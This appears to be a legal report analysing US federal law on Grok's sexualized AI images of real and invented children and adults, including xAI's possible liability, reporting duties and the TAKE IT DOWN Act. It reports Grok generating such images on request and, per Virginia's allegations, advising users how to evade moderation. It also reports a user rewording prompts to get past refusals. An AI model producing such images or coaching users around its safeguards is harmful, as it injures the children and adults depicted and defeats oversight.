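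In 1996, Congress extended the federal ban to any picture that "appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held this provision unconstitutional to the extent that it prohibited pictures made without actual minors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography*. *Ferber* could not support the provision, because a wholly invented picture records no crime and has no victim whom its circulation would harm. Congress also had not limited the ban to obscene material, which the First Amendment does not protect.

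The Court also rejected the government's other reasons for the ban. The government argued that abusers might use invented images to seduce children, but the Court said Congress can't ban speech that adults may see just because it could reach a child. The government also argued that the images might encourage abuse, but it had shown only a remote connection. It claimed that a ban would help shrink the market for real CSAM, and the Court replied that if invented images were interchangeable with real ones, few producers would risk prosecution by abusing real children. Finally, the government argued that prosecutors couldn't tell real pictures from fakes, and the Court answered that lawful speech does not lose its protection because it resembles unlawful speech.

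Congress responded in 2003 by rewriting clause (B) around the word "indistinguishable." That excludes crude fakes but does not resolve the Court's main objection, since even a very realistic image can show a child who does not exist. The First Circuit has repeated a rule from 2004 that the government "must prove that an image depicts actual children" to sustain a conviction. Congress also hedged by giving defendants a defense in Section 2252A(c) if they can show that nobody used an actual minor to make the picture, though this defense is not available for morphed images under clause (C).

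The challengers in *Free Speech Coalition* did not contest clause (C), and the Court did not rule on it. The justices did remark that the pictures this clause covers "implicate the interests of real children," which makes them more like the material in *Ferber* than wholly invented pictures are. The remark was not binding, but it has been very influential in the lower courts.

### Morphed images in the appeals courts

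Four appeals courts considered the question over the next two decades. The Eighth Circuit was first. In *United States v. Bach* (2005), it upheld a conviction over a picture that combined a real boy's face with another boy's naked body. In the Second Circuit case *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), the defendant had put the faces of real girls on pictures of naked and partly naked women in sexual poses or acts. He argued that no child had taken part in anything sexual. The court upheld his conviction for possession, reasoning that the girls were at risk of reputational and psychological harm because viewers could recognize their faces.

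In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), the Sixth Circuit upheld an award of $150,000 to each of two girls whose stock photographs a lawyer had altered into explicit pictures. The lawyer, Boland, was an expert witness for people charged with possessing child pornography. He seems to have had no sexual motive and made the pictures to show courts how hard it was to tell a fake from a real image. The girls' families sued under the federal laws that allow victims to claim damages. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect the pictures, even as courtroom exhibits.

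The Eighth Circuit later reached a similar result on different grounds in *United States v. Anderson* (2014). Anderson had put the face of his 11-year-old half-sister on a picture of adults having sex and sent it to her. Unlike in *Bach*, the body belonged to an adult. Because no child had been abused to make the picture, the court doubted that it belonged to the category of unprotected speech recognized in *Ferber*. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction on speech is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The court found that the law met this standard because protecting a real child from such a picture is a compelling interest, and a less restrictive law would not have protected her.

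In *United States v. Mecham* (2020), the Fifth Circuit sided with the Second and Sixth. Mecham had put his grandchildren's faces on the bodies of adults in pornography. The court held that the First Amendment does not protect morphed child pornography, so the court did not need to apply strict scrutiny.

These rulings strongly support prosecutions over explicit Grok images of real children, but offer weaker support for prosecutions over milder ones, because the altered pictures in all of the cases were pornographic. The outcome for milder images could also depend on which court's approach applies. If morphed images are unprotected as a category, a court only has to decide whether a picture fits the statutory definition. Under *Anderson*, a defendant could argue that a swimsuit picture causes less harm, so the government has a weaker interest in punishing him.

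Federal prosecutors already bring cases over AI-altered images of real children. Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* reports that these made up most of the federal AI cases its author had seen.

### Obscenity and the *Anderegg* appeal

If no real child is recognizable, the government can prosecute under section 1466A, the other part of Congress's 2003 response. Its main provisions cover any obscene picture, including a drawing, that shows a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The statute expressly does not require the minor to exist.

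"Obscene" is a constitutional term, and a work is obscene only if it meets all three parts of the test from *Miller v. California* (1973). The average person, applying community standards, must find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest, roughly an unhealthy interest in sex. The work must depict sexual conduct in a patently offensive way. It must also, as a whole, lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A photorealistic picture of a young child in a sexual act would very probably meet all three parts, but community standards vary, and a jury has to apply them to each work.

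The most important test of how section 1466A applies to AI images is the prosecution of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer. The government alleges that he used Stable Diffusion, an image generator installed on his laptop, to make hundreds of realistic images of naked or partly clothed children, some of them in sexual acts. It also alleges that he sent some to a minor on Instagram. Prosecutors concede that the charged images do not show any actual child. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring obscene material to a child under 16.

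The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the others. The government appealed, and on August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The decision relies on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material in his own home. In *Osborne*, the Court made an exception for pictures of real children, to protect those children. The Seventh Circuit had to decide which rule applied to obscene pictures of children who do not exist.

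The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because the computer and the software had traveled in interstate commerce. The court replied that Stanley's film reels had almost certainly done so too. The government also argued that *Stanley* protects only pornography involving adults, but the court found that the ruling was based on the privacy of the home, not on what the films showed.

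The government then repeated many of its arguments from *Free Speech Coalition*: grooming, the risk of making abuse seem normal, the market for real CSAM, and the difficulty of telling real images from fakes. The last argument is much stronger in 2026 than it was in 2002. The judges acknowledged "some misgivings" about applying the old precedent to modern image generators, but held that only the Supreme Court could change it. Two of the three added in a concurring opinion that they would welcome its guidance. They also noted, as the government had not, that researchers have found real CSAM in a major dataset used to train image generators. Demand for artificial images might therefore feed demand for real ones. In November, Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

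The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggest. It binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, it concerns possession at home, and it leaves the production, distribution and transfer charges against Anderegg in place. It is also a poor fit for Grok, because Anderegg ran the model on his own machine, while a Grok user receives each picture from xAI over the internet. The Supreme Court has held that the right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to import it or transport it across state lines. Prosecutors could therefore charge the user with receiving the picture instead of possessing it, and pictures that @Grok posts in public threads are not private.

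### The tests applied to Grok's images

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a 14-year-old and Grok returns a realistic picture of her in a sexual act. She is an identifiable minor because she is recognizable and under 18, and the picture appears to show her in conduct on the statutory list, so it is CSAM under clause (C). All four appeals courts that ruled on morphed images upheld liability for comparable pictures. The user has no right to keep the picture at home, because *Osborne* allows the government to punish possession when the victim is real.

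If Grok returns a picture of the girl just standing naked, the prosecution has to prove lascivious exhibition. In most circuits it could point to the picture's focus, the pose and the evident purpose. A jury would probably convict, because undressing a child's school photo is a deliberate act. In the D.C. Circuit, under *Hillie*, the picture itself would have to contain something sexual. Some naked pictures in the category of explicit images of real children might therefore fall outside the federal definition, though a prosecutor would have a good case on most of them.

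Clause (C) does not apply to a realistic child whom Grok invented, because there is no identifiable minor. The wording of clause (B) covers a sufficiently explicit picture, but *Free Speech Coalition* makes a conviction under it doubtful. That leaves section 1466A, which requires that the picture both show sexually explicit conduct and be obscene. A picture of a sexual act would normally qualify, but one of an invented child in an ordinary swimsuit almost certainly would not, because it is hard to see how it depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way. Some of the 23,338 sexualized images of children that CCDH estimated may well be swimsuit pictures of this kind. However, a child who looks invented may be real, and clause (C) does apply if the user supplied a real child's photo and the child is still recognizable.

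The law is hardest to apply when Grok depicts a real child in a bikini, underwear or transparent clothing. The child is an identifiable minor, so the connection to a real child is easy to prove, but it is not easy to prove that the picture shows sexually explicit conduct. This case also matters most for the public images of January 2026, since the reports of minors on the @Grok account mostly describe minimal clothing rather than nudity.

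Transparent clothing is the easier case. If a viewer can see the genitals or pubic area through the fabric, the picture displays them, and even the position the Justice Department took in 1993 and later abandoned would have covered it. It doesn't matter that the model generated what is under the fabric, because clause (C) concerns what the image appears to show. The prosecution would still have to prove that the display is lascivious.

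If the picture shows the child in an opaque bikini, prosecutors would start from *Knox* and the 1994 declaration, which both reject any requirement of nudity. They would then argue that the picture differs from a family beach photo because the child was dressed and somebody had her clothes removed. Under the *Dost* factors, that bears on whether the attire is inappropriate and whether the picture is designed to arouse. Users often make their requests publicly and may state their purpose outright. In the Eighth Circuit, where captions count, a prosecutor could argue that a request posted above the picture works like a caption. If the user also asked for a sexual pose or a close view of the covered area, the picture would resemble the tapes in *Knox*.

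The defense has a good argument that most of the pictures lack the focus that made the tapes in *Knox* criminal. The girls in those tapes wore swimwear, but the camera focused at length on one part of their bodies. A full-length picture of a child standing in a bikini has no such focus, and millions of lawful photographs look the same. The user's motive can't make such a picture illegal, because under *Williams* the material must in fact be lascivious. The Second Circuit, which does use the *Dost* factors, has likewise held that a defendant's intent alone is not sufficient. The Constitution also supports the defense, since *Ferber* allowed bans on child pornography only where the forbidden conduct is "suitably limited and described," and none of the morphed-image rulings concerned a child in ordinary swimwear.

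The defense seems to have the stronger argument when the edit only changes the clothes, and the prosecution when it also adds a sexual pose and draws attention to the covered area. It is unclear which side has the stronger argument about the image that @Grok posted on December 28. The account's "apology" described the two girls' attire as sexualized, which is relevant under *Dost* but does not settle whether the picture focuses on the areas that the statute lists. Clause (C) does not apply at all if the girls are not real.

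The Supreme Court could settle the matter by ruling on a prosecution under clause (C) over a picture of a real child in opaque clothing. It would have to decide whether a child can "exhibit" a covered part of the body, and whether the lasciviousness must come from what the child appears to be doing or can come from how someone designed the picture. If it read the law broadly on both points, it would also have to decide whether the First Amendment allows Congress to punish a morphed image that shows neither nudity nor a sexual act.

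Such a ruling may be a long way off. The Justice Department describes the disagreement among the circuits as narrow and notes that the Court has repeatedly refused to hear challenges to the *Dost* factors. Many of those challenges come from men who secretly filmed naked children, so the Court could resolve one of them without addressing clothing. Congress could act sooner by amending the definition. When the Ninth Circuit (2025) upheld Hutton's conviction for filming his stepdaughter in the bathroom, Judge Susan Graber agreed with the result but wrote that considering a defendant's state of mind stretches the meaning of the current text. She suggested that Congress consider clarifying it.

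## Whether xAI itself could commit the federal offense

When a Grok image meets the federal definition of CSAM, the user who requested it has usually committed a crime, because knowingly receiving or possessing such an image is a federal offense. Whether xAI has also committed an offense depends on what the company did with the image and what its employees knew.

A company can commit these offenses. They apply to any "person," which in federal statutes normally includes corporations. One of the defendants in the leading case on the knowledge requirement, *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), was a video distribution company. A court can fine a convicted company up to $500,000 for each felony, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more.

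### Production under section 2251

Section 2251 carries the heaviest penalties, 15 to 30 years in prison for a first offense. It punishes anyone who "employs, uses, persuades, induces, entices, or coerces" a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct in order to produce a picture of it. The crime therefore depends on what the offender gets the child to do. When xAI's model alters a girl's school photo, she has done nothing sexual, and nobody has used her to engage in the conduct that the new picture shows, even though the model used her photo.

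The Seventh Circuit read the section this way in *United States v. Howard* (2020). Howard had filmed himself in a sexual act next to a sleeping, clothed child, and the government argued that he had "used" the child as an object of sexual interest. The court threw out his production convictions because the child had not engaged in sexually explicit conduct. Section 2251 fits even less well when Grok alters a photo of a girl who was nowhere near the user. The federal definition of "producing" includes manufacturing and publishing, but that broadens only the part about making the picture, so prosecutors would still have to prove that the child engaged in sexually explicit conduct.

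### Altered images under section 2252A

In 2008 Congress added an offense that fits Grok much better. Section 2252A(a)(7) makes it a crime to knowingly produce "with intent to distribute," or to distribute, child pornography that is "an adapted or modified depiction of an identifiable minor." The child need not have taken part in any sexual conduct. The maximum sentence is 15 years, with no minimum. Other parts of section 2252A prohibit distributing, receiving or possessing any kind of CSAM, and reproducing it for distribution.

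The public reply on X satisfies the physical part of (a)(7) almost completely. When a user tagged @Grok under a child's photo, xAI's software made an altered picture for posting and then posted it. X Corp. stored the picture and showed it to other users, so a prosecutor could accuse both companies of distribution. The ban on reproduction would apply to the further copies that X's systems make as a picture spreads, though it adds little to a case about the original. Both companies also possess any of these pictures that remain on their servers.

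In the private app, only the person who requested the image receives it, so xAI could argue that it has distributed nothing. Three plaintiffs from Tennessee reject this in Martin, Chalos and colleagues' *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed against xAI in a California federal court on March 16. They argue that xAI produced the images, held them on its servers and distributed them to the customer. They point out that the uploaded photos were lawful and became CSAM only when Grok altered them, so the user received something illegal that he did not have before.

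Case law on file sharing supports the plaintiffs. In *United States v. Shaffer* (2007), the Tenth Circuit held that a man distributed CSAM by leaving it in a folder from which strangers could download it. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on that court, compared him to the owner of a self-service gas station, who distributes gasoline even though the customers work the pumps. An app that delivers images automatically resembles the gas station, but Shaffer knew what was in his folder.

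The plaintiffs' own images allegedly came through another company's app, which sent requests to Grok. They allege, "on information and belief," that such apps have to use xAI's servers and that xAI therefore still made and delivered each picture. If that is right, the analysis is the same as for xAI's own app. But according to the *Class Action Complaint*, xAI announced its image service for outside developers on January 28, 2026, and the man who allegedly made the images had been arrested in late December. The plaintiffs will have to prove that his app had access to Grok before his arrest.

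A user who makes an altered image only for himself does not violate (a)(7), because he does not intend to distribute it, though he still receives and possesses it. In the private app, xAI's conduct may therefore fit the production offense better than the user's.

### What somebody at xAI must have known

All of these section 2252A offenses require the defendant to act "knowingly." In *X-Citement Video*, the company's owner had sold an undercover police officer tapes of a performer who was under 18 when she made them. The Supreme Court held that the prosecution had to prove the defendant knew both that the material was sexually explicit and that it showed a minor. The case concerned the neighboring section 2252, which uses nearly the same language. A user who uploads a girl's photo and asks Grok for a sexual picture of her will often know both facts, but probably nobody at xAI saw the picture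 before the user did.

A corporation acquires knowledge through people. Under a rule the Supreme Court adopted in 1909, a company is criminally responsible for what its employees do as part of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. Grok is not an employee, so its statement that one of its images may have violated US law does not count as the company's knowledge, although a person who read the statement would have learned something from it.

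Prosecutors sometimes combine what several employees know to show what a company knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit allowed a jury to add together the knowledge of tellers and other staff in convicting a bank of failing to report large cash withdrawals. The D.C. Circuit was more skeptical in a 2010 fraud case, warning that combining innocent people's knowledge can create guilt that no individual had. Even the First Circuit's approach may not help prosecutors much against xAI. If one engineer knew that Grok would undress people and another knew that users uploaded photos of children, the company knew what its product could do but still might not have known that a particular picture existed.

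Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, accuses SpaceX of having "knowingly designed a product" without the necessary safeguards, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026). A prosecutor would have to connect that knowledge about the design to CSAM that the company produced or distributed.

One way to make that connection is to argue that a distributor does not need to know which items are illegal. Someone who ships a crate of tapes knowing that some are CSAM can be convicted even if he does not know which ones. If internal messages showed that xAI's managers were practically certain that each day's output included CSAM and kept the service running anyway, the comparison would be serious.

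A conviction of xAI based only on general awareness seems unlikely. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a state could not convict a bookseller over an obscene book without proof that he knew what was in it, since sellers would otherwise stock only what they had inspected. Congress also appears to assume that general awareness is not a crime. Every large online service knows that some users trade CSAM, yet section 2258A expressly leaves services free not to search for it, which would make little sense if that awareness made them all criminal distributors. Grok differs from these services because it makes the pictures itself, but a court will probably still give the comparison great weight.

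### Willful blindness

Defendants can't protect themselves by deliberately avoiding the truth. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court drew on criminal law to define willful blindness. The defendant must believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness, which means ignoring a substantial risk, is not enough.

The best evidence against xAI on this point may be Grok's published system prompts, especially the instruction that words like "girl" need not imply a minor. A prosecutor could call this a deliberate decision not to notice children. xAI could answer that adults also use those words, and that the instruction guided how the model interpreted requests and did not stop employees from looking at the results. xAI's intent in writing the instruction would matter a great deal, and only its internal records are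 likely to show it.

xAI's main defense is that it does look, and screening every prompt and output would be hard to reconcile with deliberate ignorance. But this defense carries its own risk. If a classifier flagged a picture as likely CSAM and the system delivered it anyway, prosecutors would ask who had set the threshold and who had seen the flags. Switching off a classifier because it found too much would come close to the conduct that *Global-Tech* describes.

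### Aiding and abetting

Prosecutors could instead treat the user as the main offender and xAI as an accomplice. A federal statute punishes anyone who aids and abets a crime as though they had committed it. This approach avoids the argument over who "produced" the image, but prosecutors would have to prove that xAI meant to help the crime succeed.

Three recent Supreme Court decisions make that difficult to prove against a company with many customers, although all three were civil cases. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack argued that social networks had aided the group by hosting and recommending its posts. The Court unanimously held that the networks were not liable, because knowing that terrorists were among their users and failing to remove them did not amount to consciously taking part in the attack. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025),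 Mexico alleged that American gunmakers knew some dealers were supplying traffickers and kept selling through them. The Court again ruled unanimously for the companies, finding that Mexico had described indifference to crime at most and had not plausibly alleged that the gunmakers wanted the illegal sales to happen.

*Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026, concerned an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were pirating music. The Supreme Court held that the provider was liable for contributory copyright infringement only if it intended the infringement, either by inducing it or by offering a service tailored to it. Knowing about the infringement was not enough. Copyright has its own rules, but the decision makes it harder to argue that xAI became its users' accomplice just by continuing to serve them.

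xAI is in a weaker position than these defendants in one way. The social networks in *Taamneh* did not write the terrorists' posts, and a gunmaker is far away when somebody fires the gun. Grok performs the central act of the offense at the moment of the user's request. Oregon also alleges that "Spicy" mode was part of an effort to distinguish Grok from competitors and attract users, as Silverman reports. That could be evidence of inducement, but sexual pictures of consenting or invented adults are generally legal. To use "Spicy" mode against xAI in a CSAM case, prosecutors would need evidence that the company had wanted customers who were looking for pictures of children.

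Virginia alleges that its investigators found Grok advising users on how to avoid the moderation, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk’s SpaceX Over Grok* (2026). A human employee who gave a customer that advice about CSAM could well be an accomplice, but when a chatbot gives it, prosecutors still have to find a person who intended the result or who knew about the advice and chose to let it continue.

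It might be easier to hold the people who run such a company criminally liable under German law. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the user would normally be the main offender and that the person responsible for the model could be liable for supporting the offense. "Conditional" intent can be enough, which roughly means recognizing that a crime may follow and accepting it. Content moderation and features for sharing images would affect the result. The company itself could not be guilty, because German criminal law applies only to individuals.

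### Notice of particular images

The position changes when somebody reports a specific picture to xAI or X. An employee who opens the report, sees explicit CSAM and leaves it online knows what the company is distributing. The same reasoning applies to possession if the company keeps the file without a lawful reason. *Taamneh* and *Cox*, which limit accomplice liability, would be much less useful as a defense because the charge would concern the company's own distribution or possession.

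In 2001, BuffNET, an internet provider in Buffalo, New York, pleaded guilty to criminal facilitation, a state misdemeanor. Investigators had told it that a newsgroup on its servers contained child pornography, and it had failed to act. The case is weak as precedent because New York's offense has different elements from the federal ones and BuffNET never had a trial. But it shows what kind of evidence persuaded a prosecutor to charge a provider and the provider to admit guilt.

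A defendant must have the required knowledge at the time of the act, so a complaint can't make Grok's earlier automatic production of an image a knowing crime. It can make later production harder to excuse if the same user returns with the same child's photo. Stanciuc reports that in *Harwood*, xAI alleges that Grok refused the defendant's prompts and that he repeatedly changed them to get around its moderation. xAI relies on this to show that he was determined. If employees saw the refusals while he was still active, the logs of those refusals might also be evidence that they had been warned about him.

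The letters that officials sent in January 2026 gave less specific notice. The group of state attorneys general asked xAI to ensure that Grok could no longer produce such images or CSAM and to eliminate what it had already produced, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026). After those letters, xAI's leaders could not plausibly claim to be unaware of the problem, though the letters may not have identified any particular file. Ignoring them would help a prosecutor argue willful blindness, mainly if someone at the company then decided not to look for such material.

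Whether xAI had knowledge also depends on which company received the notice. A moderator at X Corp. who sees a reported picture gives X Corp. knowledge of it, but xAI is a separate corporation, even though the two have the same owner. Prosecutors would have to show that the information reached xAI's staff or that the same people were acting for both companies.

### The duty to report

Section 2258A requires online service providers to report apparent CSAM offenses to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible after they gain actual knowledge of them. Providers don't have to monitor users or search for CSAM. A provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $600,000 the first time, or up to $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users. Silverman reports that Grok's AI features had about 117 million monthly users as of March 2026. xAI's government affairs executive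 Fernández (2026) wrote to Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, that the company accepts it has obligations under section 2258A.

The section requires a provider to report an apparent offense but lets it decide which of the listed details to include, such as the user's identity, location and the images themselves. A report can therefore comply with the law and still be nearly useless to the police. After reporting, the provider must preserve the report's contents for a year, which requires it to keep material that would otherwise be illegal to possess.

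Section 2258B bars most civil claims and criminal charges against providers arising from reporting and preserving the material, unless the provider commits intentional misconduct or acts with malice, with reckless disregard of a risk of physical injury, or for an unrelated purpose. The provider must also limit which employees can see the images. If xAI finds CSAM that Grok made and reports the user, section 2258B protects xAI for making the report but not for generating the image. The report might also help prove what xAI's staff knew from then on.

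### xAI's reporting record

The published figures come from different periods and count different things.

| Figure | Period | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 135,000 reports by xAI | 2025 | NCMEC and xAI |
| Fewer than 13,500 of those reports initially actionable | 2025 | Oregon, citing data given to Congress |
| 116,850 reports by xAI and X Corp. together | December 2025 | Oregon |
| 220,234 reports by xAI and X Corp. together | January 2026 | Oregon |
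| Over 127,000 reports by xAI | January 1 to April 22, 2026 | xAI, in its letter to Grassley |
| 73,604 reports, 52,222 suspended accounts and at least 244 arrests | 2026, up to mid-July | xAI, in its complaint against Harwood |

The figures in the last row, which KEYT (2026) quotes from the complaint, conflict with the letter. A running total can't fall from 127,000 in April to 73,604 in July, so xAI must have been counting differently. The lower number might leave out resubmitted reports or include only those connected to suspended accounts, but xAI does not appear to have explained the difference. Using the April figure also lowers X Corp.'s minimum share of the January reports from 66 percent to 42 percent.

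Oregon's figure for actionable reports seems to come from NCMEC. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarizes NCMEC's finding that more than 90 percent of xAI's 2025 reports were originally inactionable because they had too little information about the user. Ten percent of 135,000 is 13,500. NCMEC also found that xAI later resubmitted all of the reports with more complete information, including locations.

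The two sides describe that correction differently. NCMEC says it met with xAI's staff at the company's headquarters and eventually had to take the problem to X Corp., which intervened. Fernández says xAI "promptly arranged a live meeting" after receiving feedback in late 2025 and had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users by January 10. If NCMEC counts resubmitted reports as new ones, some of the jump between December and January might come from corrected paperwork. Oregon treats the jump as evidence of weak safeguards.

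A report also doesn't always mean that an AI model made CSAM. Across all companies in 2025, NCMEC received over 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM and over 30,000 reports of users trying to make it by uploading a file and writing a prompt. Many more reports involved existing CSAM files that people had put into an AI system. xAI's totals may include all three kinds of report, and a high total can reflect good detection as well as heavy abuse.

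Lieff Cabraser, the law firm representing several alleged victims, says xAI "declined" to include information that would have let police find offenders. NCMEC describes the missing information in its summary but does not say xAI refused to provide it. The plaintiffs do allege a refusal in Jane Doe 4's case. According to Michigan Public (2026), they say xAI sent NCMEC a single tip about her, in February, after her stepfather made an especially violent request. They also say the tip contained none of the images and that xAI failed to supply the stepfather's IP address even after officials asked for it several times.

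That allegation is hard to reconcile with xAI's April letter, in which Fernández wrote that every report submitted in 2026 contained an improved set of user data. He also wrote that xAI had added IP addresses but did not say when. By August, NCMEC was satisfied that xAI had made substantial improvements. xAI's reports now include the user's prompts where relevant and, in most cases, location information, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). A prompt makes it much easier to prove what the user intended and gives investigators a record of what xAI's system received before it made or refused an image.

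### Testing a model for CSAM

Oregon and the Tennessee plaintiffs criticize xAI's safety testing. The most direct way to test whether a model will make CSAM is to prompt it to, but a tester who succeeds has created contraband. As of January 2026, section 2252A had no exception for research or safety work. An employee who kept the output could be guilty of possession, and one who sent it to a colleague could be guilty of distribution. An attempt is also a crime. Using an invented child would not remove the risk, because the obscenity law, section 1466A, could still apply.

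The existing defenses are of little help to a company that deliberately makes CSAM to test its filters. A person who possesses fewer than three illegal images has a defense if he promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, but serious testing involves thousands of prompts. Section 2258B protects reporting and preservation, which don't include making images for a test. Prosecutors might well decline to charge a careful tester, but a company's lawyers can't be sure of that.

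Developers can learn a lot without the legal risk of testing for CSAM directly. The *Class Action Complaint* alleges that a model able to make sexualized images of adults can't be reliably prevented from making CSAM. If that is right, a developer can test the model on photos of consenting adults and treat failures as a warning that it could also make CSAM. The Reuters test of January 2026 worked in much the same way, and Grok did badly. Legal risk may keep a company from testing for CSAM directly, but it does not explain why xAI released a tool that failed this kind of test.

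Lawmakers have proposed more protection. In November 2025, the British government proposed allowing authorized testers, including AI developers and child-protection groups, to check whether models can produce CSAM. In the US, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act in 2025, which would give limited legal protection to developers who follow recommended practices for finding CSAM in their training data. Companies reported more than 12,000 instances of CSAM in training data to NCMEC that year. The bill doesn't cover testing what a model can generate, so developers would still need permission for that.

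### What the Justice Department has done

In August 2025, months before the surge, the Consumer Federation of America (2025), a consumer advocacy group, asked all 93 US Attorneys' Offices, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Grok's image tool. The group's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026), sent on January 5, 2026, called for enforcement against xAI itself for "creating and distributing" CSAM.

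That month, a Justice Department spokesperson told CNN that the department would aggressively prosecute anyone who produced or possessed AI-generated CSAM. The word "produced" could cover a company. But the known criminal cases involve users, and not all are federal. Harwood, for example, faces state charges in South Carolina. xAI has reported a total of at least 244 arrests, without specifying how many were federal or how many led to convictions.

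Some users' cases overlap with civil suits against xAI. One plaintiff in a class action in San José alleges that her father used Grok to alter images of her as a minor, which he did not share on X. Police arrested him on CSAM charges. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI asked the judge to pause the suit during related criminal proceedings. The judge refused in September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

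The press does not seem to have reported any federal criminal charge against xAI over the images as of December 6, 2026. The Justice Department's most visible action involving the company has been to partly support its challenge to Minnesota's nudification law. In a statement filed on August 18, the department argued that the law reaches further than federal law, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* notes that the department also warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow the AI industry, but did not explicitly ask the judge to block the law.

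The filing concerned a state's power over nudification tools, not whether xAI broke the CSAM statutes, but it suggests that the department is wary of rules aimed at companies that provide AI tools. Virginia's attorney general told Reuters that states had "stepped into the breach" because the federal government had not acted. A later administration could still take a different view of the January images, because federal law sets no time limit for prosecuting felonies under section 2252A.

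## What the TAKE IT DOWN Act forbids and what it requires of X

The CSAM statutes protect only children, so an adult whom Grok digitally undressed in a photo has to rely on other laws. The main federal one is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. Its ban on publishing intimate images without consent took effect immediately, so it already applied when Grok's account posted large numbers of altered photos on X. Congress gave platforms a year to prepare for the Act's removal requirement, which has been in force since May 19, 2026.

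### The crime of publishing a digital forgery

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) contains separate offenses for authentic images and for fakes, which it calls digital forgeries. A digital forgery is an intimate visual depiction of an identifiable person, made with AI or other software, that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic picture of that person. The definition includes altered real photographs. What prosecutors have to prove depends on whether the person depicted is an adult or a minor.

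| | Adult | Minor |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Knowingly publishing a digital forgery of an identifiable person through an online service | The same |
| Consent | The person did not consent to the publication | Not an element |
| Earlier exposure | The person did not voluntarily expose what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting | Not an element |
| Public concern | What the picture shows is not a matter of public concern | Not an element |
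| Harm or purpose | The publisher intends harm, or the publication causes harm, including psychological, financial or reputational harm | The publisher intends to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire |
| Longest prison term | 2 years | 3 years |
| Longest term for threatening to publish | 18 months | 30 months |

Consent to the making of a picture does not establish consent to its publication, so someone who let a friend try Grok on her photo has not agreed to have the result posted on X. The court must order anyone convicted of unlawful publication to pay restitution and to forfeit the proceeds and any personal property used in the crime.

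In one respect the offense is harder to prove when the victim is a child, because the prosecution must show that the publisher acted with a particular purpose. When the victim is an adult, it is enough that the publication caused harm, even if the publisher intended none. A user who asks for a sexual picture of a classmate plainly has such a purpose, but a company whose software answers requests automatically may not.

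Defendants could argue that images posted in public threads don't meet the realism requirement, because readers could see the original photo, the request and a reply from an account named Grok, so few would have mistaken the result for a real photograph. The thread probably doesn't matter, because the statutory test compares the picture itself, "viewed as a whole," with an authentic one, and anyone can save the picture and repost it alone. But a court could decide otherwise, since judges tend to read ambiguous criminal statutes narrowly.

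The Act exempts police and intelligence work, people who publish intimate pictures of themselves, and disclosures reasonably intended to help the person shown. It also exempts good-faith disclosures for legal, medical, scientific or educational purposes, and reports of unlawful content. CSAM and pictures that fall under the main provisions of section 1466A, the obscenity statute, are exempt too, but anyone who publishes such material faces heavier penalties under the laws that cover it.

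For pictures of children, this offense covers only those that are intimate but not CSAM. A plain nude of a real child falls under it if a court does not consider the picture lascivious, which could happen in a number of cases under the D.C. Circuit's *Hillie* test. A topless picture of a teenage girl also falls under it, because the CSAM definition does not list breasts. A topless picture of a girl who has not reached puberty could fall outside both laws, because the intimate-image definition includes only the "post-pubescent" female nipple.

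The Act also has no counterpart to the CSAM rule that covers people who were children in the source photo. It defines a minor as someone under 18. If a user takes the school photo of a woman who is now 30 and has Grok remove her clothes, and the result is not CSAM, she probably counts as an adult for this offense.

### Nudes, bikinis and a misplaced clause

Congress borrowed the definition of "intimate visual depiction" from U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, a 2022 law on civil suits. It covers pictures that show:

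- the uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or post-pubescent female nipple of an identifiable person;
- sexual fluids on, or coming from, an identifiable person's body;
- an identifiable person engaging in sexually explicit conduct.

A realistic nude of a real adult easily meets this definition. If somebody posts it on X without that person's consent, the other elements should rarely be hard to prove. The person never exposed the body in the picture, because the model invented it, and a fake nude of a private person is hardly a matter of public concern. A defendant might argue that a fake nude of a politician is a matter of public concern, but would have to explain how the invented body relates to a public question.

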